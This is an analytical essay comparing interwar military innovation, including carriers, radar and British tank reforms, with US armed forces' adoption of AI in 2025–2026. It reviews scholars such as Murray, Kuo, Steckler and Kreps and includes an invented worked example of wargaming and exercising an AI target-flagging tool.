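Sweeney, a US Air Force officer, uses Moffett to argue for long tenure. Air Force commanders usually serve two years, or four at most. He quotes a former senior member of a disbanded US command who thought a job took a year to learn and its holder was a lame duck after eighteen months, which leaves six useful months in a two-year post. Sweeney proposes putting one general in charge of AI adoption for six years, with an option to extend to ten, and cites Moffett's twelve years and Seeckt's six in support.

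These examples come from Krepinevich's study of four successes, which alone cannot show that tenure made the difference. Milne ran the British Army for seven years, from 1926 to 1933, but his changes did not last. A long tenure can't make a programme good, though it probably helps a good one survive.

Sweeney's other main proposal is to place AI engineers in ordinary squadrons. They would start with tedious jobs such as scheduling and fuel planning, where errors are easy to spot, and would not test a new fuel tool on an ocean crossing. He believes Germany did well between the wars because it gave soldiers new technology early, but the German army trained with plywood-covered cars until 1932, so its soldiers learned the idea well before they had tanks. If anything, this strengthens his case, because a squadron could rehearse with a person playing the part of an AI tool before anyone buys one.

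### Radar

In *Information in War* (2022), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo ask why armed forces so often fail to use new information technology, with cases from radar to the Predator drone. According to Heather Venable's review for Air University Press, their theory has two parts. The first is whether an organisation is open, so that information and people can move around it, or closed. The second is "resonance", which is high when officers can fit the technology into their ideas about how to fight.

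The authors turned the four combinations into short stories about an American chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2040.

| Bureaucracy | Prevailing ideas | What happens to AI by 2040 | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Receptive | Local experiments fail to spread | US Army in the 1990s |
| Open | Unreceptive | New units use algorithms to fight old wars | French radar |
| Closed | Unreceptive | Very little changes | "Death rays" and early drones |
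| Open | Receptive | AI changes how the force fights | British radar |

In the first story, an Air Force colonel runs an experiment with drone swarms that casts doubt on the design of fighter squadrons. Officials whose careers depend on the existing structure hold the colonel back. Jensen and colleagues base the story on General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the US Army after the Cold War. They mention interwar tanks in one sentence, as an example of new equipment that armies added to infantry units when they should have formed armoured units.

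The French case illustrates the opposite problem, in which the bureaucracy yields but old ideas about war persist. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023) uses Pierre David, a French pioneer of radio detection, as its example of an innovator defeated by received wisdom about war. France ran many radar experiments but never settled on one approach or fitted radar into its way of fighting. It scattered its resources and lost talented people to private firms. In the paper's parallel story, money and experimental units are plentiful. A machine solves tactical problems faster than an old sergeant, but the unit's commander reports that it can't see fighting spirit. A Marine general spends heavily on machine learning to improve small infantry attacks, and little changes.

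*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023) describes officers who, when both obstacles are present, take part in AI trials for the money and expect them to fail. It cites the many interwar proposals for death rays as a reminder that failures outnumber successes like British radar.

*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (2023) uses British radar as its model of success. British scientists, officers and politicians agreed that bombers alone could not deter Germany, and they had ways to promote their ideas outside their own organisations. The case fits the theory less neatly than the table suggests, because the receptive people were often outside the RAF's leadership. Most RAF leaders still wanted bombers, and ministers had to overrule them.

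The same article found grounds for optimism in Replicator, a Pentagon programme that was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. But according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The programme had no budget of its own, and the services made it use their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services mostly chose a drone that cost about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

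The stories show how AI adoption might stall, but not how likely each outcome is. Venable also finds the book's conclusion hard to dispute, since hardly anyone would argue that technology does best where small, isolated groups are forbidden to experiment. The first article offers the most useful test, which is to watch for new command arrangements and entirely new units. That test is not enough on its own, because the French story also has many new units.

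### War games

In *Midway to Milliseconds*, Jessica Maksimov of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for war gaming. She says interwar games taught American officers what carriers could do, and that this helped them win at Midway in 1942, where Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one. She argues that leaders need similar practice now because AI systems can misread a situation and turn a local error into a crisis faster than people can react.

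Maksimov thinks the Pentagon is badly placed to run useful wargames. It has no common framework for designing games or turning their results into policy. Many exercises in its central archive are only partly documented, and it does not track how much it depends on contractors. She wants Congress to fund a joint centre that would train game designers, keep proper records and measure whether the games work.

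Midway is weak evidence for this because American codebreakers had worked out where the Japanese would attack, and Daniels also points to risky Japanese ship designs and tactics. A better example is the "through ticket", which Maksimov mentions briefly. War games helped the navy to abandon this plan to send the American fleet straight across the Pacific. Games can expose a bad plan, even though they can't prove that a plan will work. Maksimov also calls war gaming the only tool for preparing leaders, which leaves out the fleet exercises that checked the Newport games against real ships.

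### American adoption in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the strategy set up a board that can waive internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. According to ARI, the Pentagon created over 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, in the first five months of 2026.

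The United States used such tools on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran in early 2026. Central Command ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Palantir's Maven targeting software. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used the two systems to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000.

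American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, they could process far more targets than they were hitting, and faster processing would have added little. Steckler judges that the strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. He compares them with Vietnam, where counting sorties was a notoriously poor measure of progress. He does not draw the parallel with the interwar bomber forces, but they too had no good way to tell whether hitting targets would defeat an enemy. Speed is also no measure of whether the targets are the right ones. A strike on a school in Minab killed over 175 children and teachers and was under formal investigation when Steckler wrote. He does not say whether AI played a part in it.

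Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to wider use into eight bottlenecks, with autonomous drones as his main case. He builds on work by Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding about how technology spreads. He uses no interwar cases, so the parallels in the right-hand column are not his.

| Bottleneck | An example from Steckler | Closest interwar parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image recognition works about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Early naval aircraft could not carry bombs that would sink a warship |
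| Cultural inertia | The army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | British admirals used aircraft to serve the battleships' guns |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices split the work of buying one Replicator drone | The RAF controlled the Royal Navy's aircraft |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Few close ones; Congress mostly helped Moffett |
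| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese parts | The US Marines lacked landing craft in 1939 |
| Testing and evaluation | The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent in 2025 | American airmen never tested their main theory of bombing |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting in 2024 because he was unsure of using it in combat | The RAF had to practise directing fighters by radar |
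| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | None close |

Steckler's best evidence about culture is the army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that paired helicopters with drones and kept changing its methods raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95, by its commander's estimate. From 2014 the army put Apaches and Shadows under one command, but only as a stopgap while it gave up its old scout helicopters. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopter could handle, and some units deployed without their Shadows. The programme still lasted until 2025, because officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had no good way to report failure. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to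 the pairing. The German army, by contrast, criticised its own performance in its reports on the 1938 occupation of Austria.

Career prospects are also a problem. Steckler notes that officers in the army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the army as a whole. By contrast, a law reserved carrier commands for Moffett's aviators.

Steckler wants faster purchasing but stronger testing. Kane and Chaudhry also support removing old barriers, but worry that little has replaced them. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI to be reliable and controllable but named no office to check this. Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortage of parts or the need for training. He therefore concludes that what the forces have built and practised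 before a war will matter far more than what they improvise during it. Marshall made a similar point in 1994.

### A worked example

Murray links success in peacetime to "rigorous and honest experimentation", and the US Navy's sequence of game, exercise, review and redesign shows what that could mean for AI. Suppose a brigade is considering a tool that reads reports from drones, radar and patrols and flags likely rocket launchers. In this invented example, the brigade receives 100 reports an hour, 20 of them about real launchers. Each hour, its officers can check 40 reports and its artillery can hit ten targets. Without the tool, they find and hit eight launchers an hour. The tool reads all 100 reports and flags 25, 18 of them correctly.

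In the game, an officer plays the part of the tool and makes mistakes at rates that engineers have measured on similar software. The players find that the guns now limit the number of hits, because after checking the flagged reports they have 18 launchers to choose from and can hit only ten. The tool therefore adds two hits an hour. A faster tool would add none, but one that picked out the most dangerous launchers might help. The game fails if its rules assume a perfect tool. If the tool improves no decision at realistic error rates, the brigade should drop it or find another use for it.

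In the exercise, the brigade now uses the real software against soldiers who try to fool it. The soldiers put out 40 decoys, each of which produces a report, and the tool flags 30 of those reports. Its list grows to 55, more than the officers can check.

| Launchers hit per hour | No decoys | 40 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8 | about 6 |
| Tool, and officers check before firing | 10 | 10 |
| Tool, and officers fire without checking | about 7 | about 3 |

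The table assumes that officers who check never make a mistake and that the tool's list is in no useful order. Even so, the same tool can be better or worse than none, depending on how officers use it. The exercise should count as a failure if the brigade hits fewer launchers than it would without the tool, if officers stop checking, or if they approve a strike on a civilian vehicle. Umpires can test whether officers are checking by planting false targets, including civilian vehicles, and counting how many they approve.

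In an honest review, umpires from outside both the brigade and the company that made the tool compare the tool's recommendations with what was really there. Operators comment anonymously, as Steckler recommends for reporting failing systems. The review fails if people soften criticism as they pass it up to the generals, or if the records do not show which targets the officers checked.

In the redesign, the brigade might require a second sensor to confirm each target, shorten the list or assign another officer to check it. It then runs a new game and exercise with decoys the designers have not seen. The redesign fails if it works only against the old decoys, or if the company changes the software when the problem was that tired officers had stopped checking.

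Under the 30-day rule, the model inside the tool may change between exercises, a difficulty Reeves did not have on the *Langley*. The brigade can run its saved reports through each new model and reject a model that flags more decoys. But saved reports can't show whether officers will check a more persuasive model's list as carefully, so the brigade needs another exercise after a large change in the model.

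## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

When Reeves took over the *Langley*, he had one ship to improve, a known ocean to cross and a recent world war to learn from. Murray doubted in 2002 that twenty-first-century American officers would have as easy a task. In his second lecture he gave several reasons why the 1920s and 1930s might be a poor model for them, and suggested that the years from 1872 to 1914 might be a better one.

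### Murray's doubts

His main reason was that the First World War had already raised the right questions. Of the big changes in the next war, only airborne landings were still untried in November 1918. Senior officers had also seen combat, most recognised that their forces had adapted badly to the last war, and they had a fair idea who the next enemy would be. Civilian technology changed steadily, so apart from radar they had few entirely new things to understand.

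Officers before 1914 had a harder task than interwar officers. They studied Prussia's quick victory over France in 1870–71, which Murray thinks owed more to Bismarck's statecraft than to the Prussian army. (He worried that the 1991 Gulf War would mislead Americans in the same way.) Meanwhile, electricity, the telephone, the combustion engine and industrial chemistry were changing both civilian life and weapons.

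Murray argues that this did not take soldiers by surprise. They discussed the new weapons seriously in their journals, and by early 1914 some officers were working out how infantry could advance under modern fire, though most of their colleagues paid little attention. In September 1914, at Gerdauen in East Prussia, a German brigade whose commander had kept up with these ideas attacked across open ground and lost 2 per cent of its men, but one of its reserve companies attacked in the old way and lost over 50 per cent.

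The last column below applies Murray's conditions to the United States today.

| Condition | 1919–39 | 1872–1914 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent war that raised the right questions | The First World War | The Franco-Prussian War, which misled many | Ukraine and Iran, with disputed lessons |
| Leaders with combat experience | Most senior officers | Few, after decades of peace | Many from Iraq and Afghanistan, few against an equal |
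| A failure that made officers want change | Trench warfare | Mainly France's defeat | Afghanistan, a different kind of war |
| A fairly clear opponent | Yes, for most | Yes, for France and Germany | China, though with lower priority since 2026 |
| Steady change in civilian technology | Mostly | No | No |

The opponent has changed more than any other condition since Murray wrote. In 2002 he saw no major challenger and thought a major war unlikely for decades. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) is about how to deter China, and its description of Ukraine also suggests that planners have a useful war to study. Both sides there can find and hit targets kilometres behind the front within minutes, and both keep adapting with decoys and electronic warfare. But it is hard to say which lessons will last. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay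 decisive, because defences against them are developing quickly. American officers are also mostly watching this war from outside, as their predecessors watched the Battle of Britain and learned too little from it.

2026 resembles the years before 1914 most closely in civilian technology. Murray distinguishes a revolution in military affairs, which armed forces can partly control, from a larger upheaval such as the Industrial Revolution, which they can do little to influence. If AI is one of these larger upheavals, even an officer as capable as Moffett could direct only a small part of it.

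Murray's advice is much the same whichever period is the better model. He recommends serious education and honest experiments, and expects both to be harder after a long peace. The period before 1914 adds a warning about scale. Gunners had worked out how to hit targets they could not see, but they had practised with only a few guns, and the method was hard to apply once a battlefield held vast numbers of targets. A small trial of an AI tool could similarly miss problems that appear only in large-scale use.

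### Can innovation weaken an army?

Murray's conditions concern how well officers can foresee what is coming. But *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) argues that an army can innovate and fight worse as a result. A service that builds a new capability usually takes money, people and training time from its old ones, so it gains only if the new capability adds more than the old ones lose.

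Kuo expects this trade to go wrong when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers who fear for their service's future listen to radical proposals that promise more for less, interpret thin evidence generously and rush ahead despite criticism. To pay for the new capability, they cut old ones before they know whether the new one can replace them. The new capability then falls short in war, the enemy exploits the gaps, and the service has to relearn its old methods. If only commitments grow or only resources shrink, Kuo calls the gap an "undermatch" and expects slower, safer change.

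His main evidence is the British army. After the First World War the empire grew from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, and the army also had to deal with an insurgency in Ireland and help guarantee borders in western Europe. Yet it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in about two years, and its budget fell by 25 per cent between 1922–23 and 1925–26. Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart proposed fast formations almost entirely of tanks, which they said would win battles in Europe and police the empire with fewer men and less money.

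The army tried the idea in exercises, with poor results. In 1927 an infantry division marched overnight and reached the high ground before the experimental mechanised force could take it. The next year the same division, with some reinforcements, held a similar force to a stalemate. In 1934 the opposing side used mines and anti-tank guns to block the retreat of a larger mobile force. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the force's commander, George Lindsay, who had wanted to combine tanks with other arms, and Hobart's plan for an independent tank brigade won out. The general who directed the 1928 exercises had designed them to show the limits of armour, the kind of honest experiment Murray recommends. The experiment did little good because the army's leaders had largely made up their minds.

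By 1939 the British armoured division had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard. Kuo describes the army's campaign in North Africa, where it fought Erwin Rommel's German and Italian forces from February 1941. It usually had more tanks, infantry and artillery than Rommel, and the open desert suited its ideas. But its tanks attacked with little support, and Rommel drew them onto his anti-tank guns.

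British results improved from July 1942, as commanders began using infantry, artillery and tanks together again. At the second battle of El Alamein that autumn, the infantry advanced behind creeping barrages, moving curtains of shellfire that the army had used in 1918. Bernard Montgomery, the British commander, had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties.

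Murray's account of the British army is nearly the opposite of Kuo's. Montgomery-Massingberd undid most of what Milne had started, according to Murray, but Kuo says he made the tank brigade permanent in 1933 and kept to the all-tank plan. Murray presents Hobart as a reformer among officers who played polo, while Kuo presents him as one of the people responsible for the mistaken all-tank plan. Both could be right about Hobart, since the tank officers' theory could be wrong even if the cavalry officers were idle.

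Kuo and Murray agree about the remedy. Kuo cites Murray among the historians who stress poor cooperation between the arms in the desert, and Murray argues that successful innovation needs a clear tie to legacy forces. His later example is the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, in which a few stealth aircraft helped older ones destroy the country's air defences within hours. Tuck (2023), who uses Kuo's British case to argue against a fixation on novelty, points out that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British had in the First. British tank enthusiasts, by contrast, wanted to leave the older arms behind. Kuo's evidence therefore supports Murray's rule about legacy forces but weakens his picture of an army that simply refused to change.

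Only the British case tests Kuo's theory directly, and his labels are debatable. He labels the German army's situation only an undermatch, although Versailles had left the army small and it had hostile neighbours on both sides. By El Alamein, Rommel was also short of fuel and far from his main ports, so better British methods cannot explain the whole recovery.

The Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) presents Kuo's research as a warning about drones, AI and cyber weapons. A military that adopts AI might find it hard to notice that it is losing old capabilities. A headquarters that lets software rank its targets could keep all its tanks and guns but lose the analysts who know how to do the work by hand. Kuo also sees some value in what Steckler calls cultural inertia, because arguments with sceptics help a service tell good ideas from merely new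 ones.

Ruzic is more hopeful about scarcity. He argues that constraints pushed Russia to make AI systems that were cheap and quick to field, and that these choices worked better in battle than those of richer forces. But Russia was at war and could see what failed, while Kuo's theory is about peacetime, when a service can keep believing in a bad idea for years.

### Hindsight

Kuo also criticises scholars for mostly studying reforms that worked, because they then cannot tell whether the same conditions also produce reforms that fail. Rosen, for instance, left mistaken innovations out of *Winning the Next War* because he found no clear-cut American ones.

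Murray and Millett's book avoids the worst of the bias that comes from studying only successes, because several of the countries it compares did badly. The comparisons rule out technology alone as the cause, but there are too few of them to separate the effects of the other possible causes. If each of Murray's four factors can be either good or bad, there are 16 possible combinations, and a comparison of three countries can include at most three of them. The seven case studies include 21 national cases, but many of these share a government, a budget and an enemy, so they aren't independent.

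Historians also judge all 21 by the same war, which could have gone differently. If the French had held the Meuse in May 1940, the German army might now be the standard example of a force that gambled on speed and neglected logistics. Tuck quotes the historian Michael Neiberg as saying that much military history sets out to explain "why the winners won and losers lost". Murray himself warns that the outcome at the Meuse, like that of the Battle of Midway, could have been different. "There were always other roads to the future that were not taken," he writes, though he still considers the past the only guide available.

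Kuo's own choice of dates has a similar weakness. He starts in February 1941, which leaves out the British rout of an Italian army that winter, partly because he thinks Britain's 7th Armoured Division fought only minor skirmishes in it. But a detachment from that division cut off the Italian retreat at Beda Fomm. He should have counted this episode, though it may well support his argument, because the detachment included infantry and artillery as well as armoured cars.

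### What kind of technology is AI?

More cases would not help much if AI is a different kind of technology from a tank or a carrier. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity or the combustion engine. He calls it an enabler, a general-purpose technology that people can build into many others, for example to steer a drone, pick out objects in a video or help a commander plan a battle. By his definition, AI is not itself a military innovation. The carrier became one when navies used it as a mobile airfield, and in 2018 he thought no military use of AI had yet qualified.

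Horowitz expects the spread of military AI to depend on where the useful versions come from. If they are close to commercial products, many countries will get them quickly and the first adopters will not stay ahead for long. If they come mainly from military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders will keep a larger advantage. He still uses the carrier as a warning, because he thinks the United States could lose its lead in AI as Britain lost its lead in carriers.

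Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe take the comparison with electricity further in *Engines of Power* (2023), arguing that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but late, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. Electric motors in factories show why the effects can take so long. Owners often began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor, and gained much more later, when each machine had its own motor and they could rearrange the floor.

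If AI follows this pattern, no single bureau can manage it the way Moffett's bureau managed naval aviation, and no single battle will show how useful it is. Those running the early war games at Newport could concentrate on one measure, the number of aircraft a carrier could launch at once. An armed force can find a measure like that for one AI tool, such as the share of real launchers it detects, but not for AI as a whole.

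A long delay seems hard to reconcile with how quickly AI has reached the battlefield. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) contrasts AI with laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management, which worked long before they were widely used. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by detecting objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. In Ukraine, developers update the Delta battle-management system within days while units are using it.

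However, Kreps describes first use, while Ding and Dafoe describe the full effect, so both accounts can be right. An armed force can install a program in a week and then take ten years to work out which staff it still needs. The contrast also applies mostly to software. Replicator's drones, which needed factories and contracts, arrived late and in small numbers.

The order of events has changed as well as the speed. The German army began to develop its methods with plywood tanks, and the RAF at Biggin Hill, before the equipment was ready. With AI, the equipment often comes first. According to Kreps, India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it.

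Kreps illustrates the danger with an older system. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed but the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps attributes the mistake partly to poor preparation, and fears that faster adoption will leave crews even less time to train.

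### Reorganising around AI

In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) accepts that AI may one day transform war but opposes redesigning American forces around it now. He is a former army officer and a vice president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, where Maksimov also works. Unlike Daniels, who presents carriers as a success to copy, he warns against repeating the failure of the Pentomic Army of the 1950s.

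The US Army expected to fight its next war with tactical nuclear weapons, so it replaced the regiments in its divisions with five smaller battle groups that could spread out to survive an atomic attack. The weapons proved politically unusable. The battle groups were too small to keep fighting for long, and their scattered command posts could not direct them well. Plummer writes that the change took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for the missions it actually had. He partly blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process, but that process began only in the early 1960s, when the army was already abandoning the design.

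Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, also uses the Pentomic division as a case. It seems to fit his theory well, because President Eisenhower was cutting the army's budget in favour of nuclear air power while the army still had to help defend Europe and South Korea. The Pentomic division is also an American innovation that did harm, and Rosen had looked for such a case without finding one.

Plummer's second argument is that AI is too unreliable to build a force around. He writes that language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, that simple camouflage defeats image recognition, and that marines once hid in a cardboard box to approach an autonomous weapon undetected. The box story was already in print by early 2023, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, and language models have improved greatly since then. His advice to use AI mainly for analysis, logistics, training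 and administration was also soon out of date, because within months American forces were using a language model to help choose targets in Iran.

That campaign shows that commanders were willing to rely on AI, but not that the AI was reliable. Steckler's finding that image recognition gets much worse on small onboard computers is better evidence for Plummer's concern, because it suggests that a good model can still fail in the field. The Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that would check for such failures.

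AI's pace of improvement may be a stronger reason for caution than its unreliability. A division designed around what AI could do in December 2025 would need changes a year later. But waiting until the technology matures would delay learning how to use it. Reeves found out what carriers could do by working with a very immature one. Plummer allows for this by asking for more field trials, including some to explore possible future doctrine. The navy could have abandoned Reeves's methods with little loss if they had failed on the *Langley*, whereas the army rebuilt its infantry divisions before anyone had fought a war in the new way.
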